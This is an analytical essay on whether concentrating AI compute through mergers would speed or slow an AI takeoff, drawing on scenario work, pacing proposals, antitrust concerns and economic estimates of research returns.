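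AI 2027 treats compute as so important because experiments limit the pace of AI research. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 AI researchers and 25% for experiments. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model, each of which is more capable at research than any person and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. This labor speeds up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because the company doesn't have enough compute for the experiments it wants to run. More copies would therefore add little, but a rival's data centers would let it run more experiments.

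The effect of the merger itself is hard to isolate. In February 2028, in the ending where the companies merge, *AI 2027* says that a "massive compute advantage" slowly gives OpenBrain the lead. OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research 200-fold, and DeepCent's speed up theirs 150-fold. Each figure compares a project with its own pace without AI help, so the gap between the figures can be small even if OpenBrain's many extra chips make its research much faster than DeepCent's. The comparison is also affected by the several months OpenBrain has spent rebuilding its models in a safer and less efficient form, and by American cyberattacks that are slowing China down.

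### How large a merger would be today

The scenario's single dominant company already looks dated. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from AI Futures Project, observes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It describes a world where two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain.

A closer race makes a merger more powerful. Absorbing its American rivals' data centers multiplies OpenBrain's compute by only 2.5, because it already has such a large share. The real OpenAI had a much smaller share at the end of 2025, so pooling the five American fleets would have multiplied its compute by 3.5. If the developers had learned nothing from one another, that would have made the leader about 1.9 times as fast with λ at 0.5 and 3.5 times as fast with λ at 1. Those are upper limits for each value of λ, because the developers do learn from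 one another. Rivals only a month behind are probably either learning from the leader, in which case a merger gains little, or making the same discoveries independently, in which case it would save a great deal of repeated work.

Smaller transfers of compute happen without mergers. Colossus 1, the data center that Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceXAI, has nearly a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. If Anthropic used the same share of it for research as it does of its other compute, and nothing else changed, its research would speed up by about 11% if λ is 0.5 and 24% if λ is 1.

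The Manhattan Project is a misleading precedent for a pooled national effort because it brought a huge amount of new money and labor to a problem that had previously had little of either. Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are already deploying more capital, relative to the size of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. A merger would mostly rearrange effort already under way. It could still speed up progress a lot, but only by ending secrecy and repetition between rivals and by running experiments too large for any of them alone.

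## The case that concentration slows takeoff

A merger would give the leading project more chips, but it would also remove rivals. A project that is six months ahead of its nearest competitor can stop for three months to study a worrying model, which would be hard with a lead of only one month. People who expect concentration to slow takeoff also argue that a few large developers can agree on a slower pace more easily than many small ones, and that one enormous organization may be bad at research.

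### What a lead is worth

Competing projects have a reason to build new capabilities first, even if that means neglecting safety. Forethought expects less of this racing in the West if there is only one Western project. How much less depends on how far behind the next competitor is. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. The gap between American companies may be much smaller. If it is only a month, as in the group's scenario with two close rivals, merging the companies would lengthen the lead over the nearest competitor to at least four months, without any new research.

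A leader that pauses can also stay ahead for longer than the length of its lead. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is known as distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American progress stopped, they would have less to copy. AI Futures Project therefore estimates that China would take about a year to catch up.

In an example from the same essay, AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to get from fully automating coding to outperforming the top human experts at nearly everything. An American project that spent a year on caution during that stage would stretch it to 2.5 years, cutting the average pace by 40%. A year is about the most one country can gain this way. AI Futures Project thinks an agreement that includes China could add years, and potentially decades.

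Theft could eliminate the lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company builds it. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but would also give China more reason to try. It doesn't know which effect is larger.

Merging the companies might not reduce racing much more than regulation would, since governments could use regulation to restrain several separate companies. Forethought also points out that teams inside one project could still race each other, but that worry seems fairly minor because the teams would have a common boss who could stop them all.

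Separate companies also have some reason to compete on safety, by publishing safety research or scrutinizing one another's models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Competition on safety may therefore make AI development more careful without slowing it.

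### Going faster to slow down later

If caution depends on having a lead, a project can gain time for it by hurrying first, a trade that Forethought calls somewhat paradoxical.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the leading American developer is 24 months from human-level AI and needs another 12 months to reach superintelligence. Its Chinese rival is six months behind throughout. A merger makes the American project 1.5 times as fast.

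| Scenario | American human-level AI | Time spent paused | American superintelligence | Length of the last stage | Chinese superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | month 24 | none | month 36 | 12 months | month 42 |
| American merger, full speed | month 16 | none | month 24 | 8 months | month 42 |
| American merger, lead spent on a pause | month 16 | 12 months | month 36 | 20 months | month 42 |
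| China also merges and becomes 20% faster | month 16 | 5 months | month 29 | 13 months | month 35 |
| China also merges and becomes 40% faster | month 16 | none | month 24 | 8 months | month 30 |

In the third row, superintelligence arrives on the same date as it would have without a merger, but human-level AI arrives eight months earlier, so the stage between them lasts 20 months instead of 12. The extra time in that stage is valuable if, as Forethought argues, safety work is most useful then, when the systems first become dangerous enough to threaten everyone.

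The last two rows assume that the American project always insists on finishing six months ahead. If China becomes 20% faster, almost all of the benefit disappears. If China becomes 40% faster, the Americans have no time to pause, and the last stage is as short as it would be if they had never planned to.

Forethought thinks an American merger would probably prompt China to speed up, and that China might be better than the US at merging its projects. China's chip shortage limits what it could do, but pooling can still strengthen its leading developer. In the research equation from the previous section, a developer that had learned nothing from its rivals would need 40% more input to become 40% faster if λ is 1, and about double its original input if λ is 0.5. A merger of two or three similar Chinese companies could provide either increase.

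### Slow by accident

A merged project might also be slow unintentionally, because of the bureaucracy and lost innovation that Forethought worries about. The pace of a research project depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to run first and when to give up on an idea. When several developers compete, the best-run one sets the pace at the frontier. A merger would leave only one management team, which may be no better than average.

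Suppose four developers have equal compute, but one is so well run that it works 1.5 times as fast as the other three. They share nothing, and λ is 0.5, so merging would double their speed if management stayed the same. But a merged project with ordinary managers would be only a third faster than the best developer was before. If bureaucracy then slowed it by a quarter, it would be no faster than that developer.

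Merging the five American fleets would make the leader at most 1.9 times as fast with λ at 0.5 and 3.5 times as fast with λ at 1. Poor management would have to cut the merged project's speed by about 47% or 71%, respectively, to cancel those gains. Those are large losses even for a government project, but the true gain is probably below these upper limits, so more ordinary mismanagement could outweigh it.

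Merging can also reduce the number of independent attempts at a breakthrough. If four developers try four different approaches, each with a 30% chance of success within a year, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. A merged project that puts everything into one approach has a 30% chance, or somewhat more if the extra chips help. The project could pursue all four, but the less promising teams would have to defend their budgets every year to managers who prefer another approach, while a separate company only has to convince its own investors.

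The argument from bureaucracy fits badly with the argument from caution. A badly run project progresses more slowly, but it gains no time for safety work, because its lead shrinks too. If the merger in the table had made the American project 20% slower, the project would have reached superintelligence in month 45, three months after China. The project's leaders would have been under more pressure to hurry than before the merger.

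### Agreement among a few

Developers could slow down together without merging. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to produce a slow takeoff, partly because less unused compute would have built up. Later that year, he and two colleagues suggested that governments could set up a project for many of the existing developers to join, or that everyone could agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year. In November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

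Two researchers outside OpenAI tried to give the most charitable version of the 2023 argument, though neither fully accepted it. In their version, only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most took the risks of AI seriously. Advanced AI also needed so much compute that everyone could see who was building it. If it took many more years to arrive, new companies might catch up, employees might leave to found rivals, and China might reach the frontier, all of which would make agreement harder.

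An agreement is more likely to hold when fewer developers have to keep it. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping it, and they decide independently, the probability that all of them do is 77% with five developers and 8% with fifty. Real developers don't decide independently, because they watch one another, so a single defection could end either agreement.

Some of the 2023 argument is out of date. Leading Chinese developers now count as frontier developers, and an agreement among the five largest American ones would not cover about 62% of the world's working AI compute. Much of that compute is used for other work, but some of it could go to a newcomer. The owners of the chips might also have to join the agreement.

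Having only a few developers hasn't been enough to produce an agreement either. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes the letter as arguing that no company or country can slow things down alone. The signatories listed by the programmer Simon Willison include senior figures such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly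 see a need to slow down but can't risk doing so alone.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress in three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The second step may be illegal. American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to restrict output as one of the clearest offenses, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could put a joint slowdown in that category whatever its motive. The law firm contrasts this with companies investing together in safety research while choosing their own development schedules, which would be safer legally but wouldn't bind anyone to a slower pace. Amodei suggests that the government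 act as a mediator or waive the antitrust rules.

A law could bind every company, including those that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that only large, established companies could afford to comply, so the rules would keep out new competitors. If that is right, a law that slowed AI development would also increase concentration, and finding both wouldn't prove that concentration had caused the slowdown.

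### What they could agree to, and who would check

AI Futures Project proposes limits on how companies divide their compute. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, whose code and results it would have to publish. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly.

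OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025. Reducing that to the equivalent of 10% would be a fivefold cut. By the research equation, its progress would slow to about 45% of its previous speed if λ is 0.5, and to 20% if λ is 1. Publication is meant to discourage companies from disguising capabilities work as safety research, because they would pay for the compute and then share what they learned with their competitors.

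Another option is to restrict which AI systems can do the research. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would make little difference if AI is improving slowly, but it would slow a fast takeoff a great deal, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest ones. Limits on compute would instead add most of their extra time at lower levels of capability.

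Amodei's version has a shorter wait. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, and wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If training a new model takes three months, a 14-day wait makes each generation about 15% longer, and a 90-day wait doubles its length. These are upper limits on the slowdown, because the previous model can keep working during the wait.

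Someone has to check that companies follow these rules. Large data centers are easy to find, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that one where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Concentration leaves fewer places to inspect but doesn't make it easier to see what happens inside them. Evaluators with the same access as employees could see this, and Anthropic has promised to admit them, as has OpenAI since. By December, though, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was complaining in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had not provided all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Tech Trenches similarly complains that when Anthropic decided to delay its next big training run, nobody outside the company could confirm the original date or the new one.

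### Who would want to slow down

A large lead or an enforceable agreement makes a slowdown possible, but someone still has to choose to slow down. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely.

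Amodei's fellow chief executives may have a milder slowdown in mind. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay the effects on everyone else but leave takeoff inside the laboratories as fast as before. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies racing for customers and investors should set their own pace, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it.

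Merging the companies could give the decision to slow down to people less willing to make it. Forethought expects a single project to be closely tied to the American government. It also warns that if leaders justify a merger as the way to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even with a larger lead. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all supported pacing in some form. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". A merger that month would have created a project much better able to slow down, but it would have put that project under a president who had just rejected doing so.

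## The case that takeoff speed drives concentration

A fast takeoff could leave one project with by far the most capable AI, even if no government or company decides to merge projects.

Tom Davidson argues in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his Open Philanthropy study, that the faster AI capabilities rise, the less time advances have to spread around the world. Other things equal, that leaves fewer actors who matter. One of them is also more likely to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

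This is an argument about capability. A leader could pull far ahead while every developer's share of compute stayed the same. Compute becomes more concentrated only if the leader then uses its lead to get more chips.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a takeoff can produce a decisive lead without being sudden. He starts from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

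No country got 30 years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could gain an equivalent lead because one company leaks much less than an entire economy. It would use everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it could stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world. Leaks and spying would speed up only a little, because people would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Kokotajlo gave such a takeoff at least a 30% chance of offering one project a decisive advantage.

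Kokotajlo later decided the argument was wrong. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compares two developers that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart.

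The following example is an illustration, not a published estimate. Two developers have equal compute and share nothing, and one starts four months after the other. The follower takes as long over each stage as the leader did, so it stays four months behind throughout. At today's pace, the lead equals four months of progress. If the leader's pace then rises tenfold over a year at a steady percentage rate, the lead equals about 28 months of progress at today's pace on the day the leader reaches the higher speed. After the leader has spent four months at that speed, the lead grows to 40 months of progress at today's pace.

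People who study the question consider that pace plausible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 40% chance that such an explosion would fit at least three years of progress into four months or less.

If the leader keeps its old secrets but both developers publish everything they discover from now on, the gap stays at four months' worth of progress at today's pace. At ten times that pace, the follower can cover it in about 12 days. In Kokotajlo's own version, the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries in-house and gets the other 90% from public research, which helps both developers equally. The lead then grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in time.

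He concluded that a strong automatic force works against a decisive advantage when many projects contribute to the takeoff. But he thought that doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain that advantage. How long a lead lasts therefore depends partly on how concentrated research already is when takeoff begins.

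Davidson's prediction of fewer actors holds in the version without sharing, though more than one may remain. Suppose a developer counts as relevant if it trails the leader by no more than a year of progress at today's pace. At that pace, an American rival one month behind and a Chinese developer six months behind both qualify. If progress is ten times faster and the lags stay the same, the American rival trails by ten months of progress at today's pace and still qualifies, but the Chinese developer trails by five years and doesn't.

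### Whether copying speeds up too

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats copying as the main obstacle to a leader pulling further ahead. In the comments, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how much copying would speed up during a takeoff. Kokotajlo argued that engineers in other countries would take about as long as ever to take apart and reproduce a new product, even if the leader was progressing at 100 times normal speed. Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since copiers start with extra clues.

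They were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost 100-fold if every country had similarly capable AI, but he expected the followers to have much worse AI, or to rely only on people. If he is right, a follower that lags has both more to copy and worse AI to copy it with. Davidson guessed that a six-month lag in a software explosion like the one in *AI 2027* would mean a gap of about a millionfold in effective compute. He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter.

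Kokotajlo made an exception for followers with far more compute. In his example, Israel leads by six months with 5% of the world's compute, and the United States has more than ten times as much. He thought the United States would catch up fairly quickly.

The research equation gives a rough idea of when that would happen. If λ is 0.5 and nobody shares anything, a follower with ten times the leader's compute gets through each stage about 3.2 times as fast. Assume the follower starts six months after the leader. If the leader needs 12 months for the whole takeoff, the follower needs less than four and finishes first. If the leader needs only six months, it finishes just as the follower is starting. The two finish together if the leader needs a little under nine months. The faster the takeoff, then, the more a head start matters relative to having more chips.

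### Who gains from each feedback loop

The number of actors left also depends on what the takeoff needs besides software. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate their own training data for it. They expect chip design to come later, partly because specialists at other companies pass on much of the knowledge in person, and chip production to come last, because it needs advanced robots. Each stage adds another feedback loop and more people whose cooperation the leader needs.

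| Feedback loops running | Who controls progress | Countries most likely involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | United States |
| Software and chip design | the same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
| Software, chip design and chip production | all of the above, plus mining, construction and energy companies | the same countries, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |

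A takeoff driven by software alone could concentrate power in one country, or even one company, if it went far enough for the leader to pull well ahead. Once new factories matter, though, the leader needs what a country with strong industry and permissive rules can offer.

Power could therefore become very concentrated early in a takeoff and spread out again later. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, software improvements quickly raise effective compute about a thousandfold and then slow down, long before chip production takes off. If progress returned to today's pace, the four-month lead in the example would again be worth only four months of progress at that pace. In their fastest scenario, followers don't benefit from such a slowdown, because software progress continues for much longer and shortens the delays in designing and making chips. The later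 stages therefore start before the first one has noticeably slowed.

### How a lead could become more compute

A company that expects its lead in AI to be temporary has a reason to use it to gain a lasting advantage. In a scenario Forethought describes, a company is the first to automate AI research, makes rapid progress, and then buys most of the world's AI compute before anyone catches up. Investors impressed by its far better demonstrations could provide the money. The company could also outbid its rivals because its better algorithms would get more out of every chip.

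Suppose an hour on a chip produces $2 worth of AI services for most developers and $4 worth for the leader, whose software is twice as efficient. The leader can outbid its rivals by offering $3 for the hour and still make money. The extra chips speed up its research, which improves its software and raises the price it can pay for more chips. Takeoff speed and compute concentration would then increase each other.

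Once the leader has more chips, the follower no longer trails by a constant lag. Forethought illustrates the general pattern with an equation for national economies whose growth speeds up as they get bigger:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. If two countries start with 60% and 40% of output and grow at the same steady rate, their shares never change. Under this equation, though, the smaller country has grown only 2.5-fold by the time the larger has grown tenfold, and the larger one's share has risen to 86%. Forethought adds that a country with less than half the world's output couldn't outgrow the rest if the others traded freely and grew as one economy. Followers in AI could similarly share their research. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be harder to form than trade embargoes, and thought a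 successful one would amount to one more project.

Several conditions have to hold before a lead in software turns into a lasting lead in compute:

- **The lead has to outlast the purchase.** Forethought thinks another company might automate its own research and obtain a similar number of chips within months or years.
- **Owners have to be willing to sell or rent.** Long contracts tie up much of the cloud companies' capacity, and Google is both the largest owner and a rival developer. SpaceXAI did rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so competing developers will sometimes hand over chips for enough money.
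- **The leader has to profit from its AI without giving away too much.** Selling access brings in revenue, but it uses chips that could be doing research and lets rivals train on the outputs.
- **More chips have to speed up research.** If they don't, the leader can dominate the market for compute without affecting takeoff speed.
- **The government has to allow it.** Forethought expects the company to lobby hard and fight antitrust cases to keep its monopoly.

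The loop between takeoff speed and compute probably works best when takeoff is neither extremely fast nor slow. New chip factories take years to build, so in a takeoff that lasts months, the leader can grow mainly by taking over existing chips. If takeoff is extremely fast, it may be over before the leader can sign contracts for them. If it is slow, rivals have time to copy the software before the leader has bought much compute.

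### If the technology sets the pace

Alternatively, takeoff speed may depend on the technology and the world's total compute, and hardly at all on the number of developers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives some support to the idea that compute drives much of AI progress. It suggests that much of the measured improvement in algorithms might come from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get bigger, rather than from steady new discoveries. If so, progress depends less on how many teams are looking for ideas. But the size of a training run depends on how much compute one developer can assemble, so this evidence doesn't show that the division of chips among developers is unimportant.

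Economists have found something similar in other industries. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) reviews decades of studies on how an industry's concentration relates to how much research its companies do. In one study from 1985, research spending relative to sales first rose with concentration and then fell, peaking where the four largest companies had 50% to 60% of the market. Concentration became much less significant once the economists accounted for how much opportunity the technology offered and how well companies could protect their inventions, and those two factors still mattered. These studies measured shares of sales in ordinary industries, and often counted research spending rather than results, so they are only a loose guide to compute and takeoff.

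Gilbert also stresses that innovation changes the structure of an industry. A successful invention by the market leader can leave its competitors far behind. If an industry is very expensive to enter, only a few companies can earn enough to make entering worthwhile. In a simulation in Nelson and Winter (1978), *Forces Generating and Limiting Concentration under Schumpeterian Competition*, companies try to raise their productivity, with uncertain success. How concentrated the industry became depended significantly on how fast potential productivity grew, how well companies could imitate one another, and how far they held back investment once they had market power. Nelson and Winter conclude in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that industries with rapid technological change tend to become more concentrated than slower ones, which is a more general form of Davidson's prediction.

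A third factor can also drive both takeoff speed and concentration. *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D with Spillovers* (Levin and Reiss) models research spending and market structure as each depending on technological opportunities and on how easily knowledge spreads. AI has at least two plausible common causes. If the best techniques work only at enormous scale, developers who reach that scale can progress quickly, but few can afford to reach it. And if software alone can drive a takeoff, it will be fast because it doesn't require building factories, and concentrated because developers won't need the cooperation of factory owners.

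A correlation between faster AI progress and more concentrated compute would therefore fit all of these accounts. Knowing which came first wouldn't show which account is right either. Developers buy chips years ahead because they expect rapid progress, so an expected takeoff could raise concentration before the takeoff begins. Better evidence would come from a change in either concentration or the speed of progress that had an outside cause.

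| Account | Two developers merge for unrelated reasons | A discovery doubles every developer's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration affects speed | the pace changes | compute shares stay the same |
| Speed affects concentration | the pace stays the same | the leader pulls further ahead and may buy more chips |
| Each affects the other | the pace changes | the leader pulls further ahead and may buy more chips |
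| Technology and total compute set the pace | the pace stays the same | depends on whether the discovery also makes it more expensive to compete |

A real merger is unlikely to be such a clean test. A government would probably order one because AI progress was already speeding up, and any acceleration that followed might have happened anyway.

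## Whether AI research is limited by compute

No merger is likely to provide a clean test of how pooling chips affects progress, so researchers have to infer the effect from how AI research uses chips. A developer needs chips both to run AI researchers and to run the experiments that test their ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, the developer with the most chips progresses fastest, and better software can't make up for a shortage of chips. If AI researchers can make do with fewer experiments, for example by choosing better ideas to test, compute matters mainly for running those researchers. Better software lets the same chips run more of them, so a small developer with excellent algorithms could keep up with a much larger one.

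### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes when plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, and complements when each is of little use alone. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

A standard formula combines experimental compute, K, and labor, L, into one quantity of research effort. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

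research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

Suppose a developer starts with one unit each of labor and chips for experiments, and automation then gives it 100 times as much labor. It could quadruple its AI labor by making its software four times as efficient, but this would add no chips for experiments. Merging with three equal rivals would quadruple both its labor and its chips.

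| σ | Research effort after automation | With software four times as efficient | With a four-way merger instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 110 | 121 |

The merger quadruples research effort in every row. When σ is 2, better software has almost the same effect without any extra chips. When σ is 0.5, better software has almost no effect, so a developer that wants to go faster has to get more compute.

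Software progress could speed up greatly even if compute and research labor are complements. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days. With σ at 0.5, the same formula gives a maximum speedup of twofold.

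A 30-fold speedup in AI research wouldn't last, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort can't rise any further. It could still compress years of progress into months before it faded. An assessment of whether compute is a bottleneck therefore has to include how large a speedup the available compute allows.

Compute per researcher has grown enormously over the past decade, which is some reason to doubt very low ceilings on how much AI research can speed up without more compute. If compute and researchers were strong complements, developers should have found most of the extra chips useless. But useful experiments may now take far more compute because models are larger, so the number of experiments per researcher may have changed much less.

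### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one developer in one year.

The method estimates σ from how much developers change their ratio of compute to labor when relative prices change. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a developer that can easily replace labor with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions won't change the mix.

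They ran the calculation in two ways:

- **Raw compute.** Labor combines with the total compute available for research. This gives a σ of 2.58, so the inputs are strong substitutes. If compute halved in price relative to wages, developers would use about six times as much of it per employee.
- **Frontier experiments.** Labor combines with the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

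The results conflict because the two versions measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a fixed amount of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages. Developers spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if it could substitute for labor. The other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. Developers still spent a growing share on these experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

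Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The data for the first are somewhat better. But if the first were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the answer, and it changes it completely.

The second version has a more basic problem. Developers don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it always equals a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every developer in every year, so the estimate depends on how developers combined labor with an input that never changed. Epoch AI also estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third figure unless the two define training differently.

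If the number of chips is fixed and σ is above 1, the software feedback loop accelerates when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1 instead, the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* responds to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so software progress may ease its own bottleneck. This doesn't help if experiments must be run near the scale of the developer's largest model, as the frontier version of the objection holds. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also lets the developer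 train a model that is effectively twice as large, and the experiments must then grow to match. The two sides therefore disagree about whether researchers must keep testing ideas near that scale.

AI could also get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If useful experiments could be a thousandth of the size of the final model instead of a hundredth, the same chips could run ten times as many. Whitfill and Wu allow for this kind of prediction in their model but assume that it doesn't improve.

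If the frontier version is right, a merged project would also have to choose between training larger models and running more experiments. Suppose four equal developers merge and use their combined compute to train a model four times as large. Each frontier experiment then takes four times as much compute, so the project can run only as many as each developer could before. It gets a more capable model, but its search for better algorithms doesn't speed up. To run four times as many experiments, it has to keep its models at the old size.

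### Estimates of r

The value of r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three fields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide, and only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. The intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

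Other estimates are no more decisive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an earlier figure of 0.83 for computer chess programs, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12.

Chan and colleagues base their 17-month estimate on the averages of Ho and Whitfill's figures, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), or about 1.31, so a tenfold speedup takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, so all nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

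The result is very sensitive to r. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Doublings needed for a tenfold speedup | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (language models) | 3.7 | 9 months |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.07 (bottom of the language-model interval) | 47 | 7 years |
| 0.83 (computer chess) | never happens | never happens |

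In the third row, software would have to become more than 100 trillion times better, and physical limits would probably stop it long before then. An r only slightly above 1 therefore supports a fast takeoff little more than an r slightly below 1 does.

The 17-month calculation shows acceleration only because its λ is suspiciously high. If λ were lowered to 1 and β left unchanged, r would fall to 0.99 and the loop would fade. This isn't a fair correction, because λ and β come from the same data and changing one should change the other.

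The calculation also leaves out compute, so its λ can't be used directly in the earlier pooling example. Suppose the number of researchers doubled over some period while their compute grew eightfold. If both inputs counted equally and σ were 1, total research input would have grown fourfold. If progress became 2.6 times as fast, counting only researchers would give a λ of 1.4, while counting both inputs would give 0.7. Merging four developers that share nothing would make them 2.6 times as fast at a λ of 0.7, compared with 7 times at a λ of 1.4.

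Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the true r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill's count of researchers is also rough, because it includes only people who have published papers in a field and omits people in neighboring fields whose ideas helped.

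### What each new model adds

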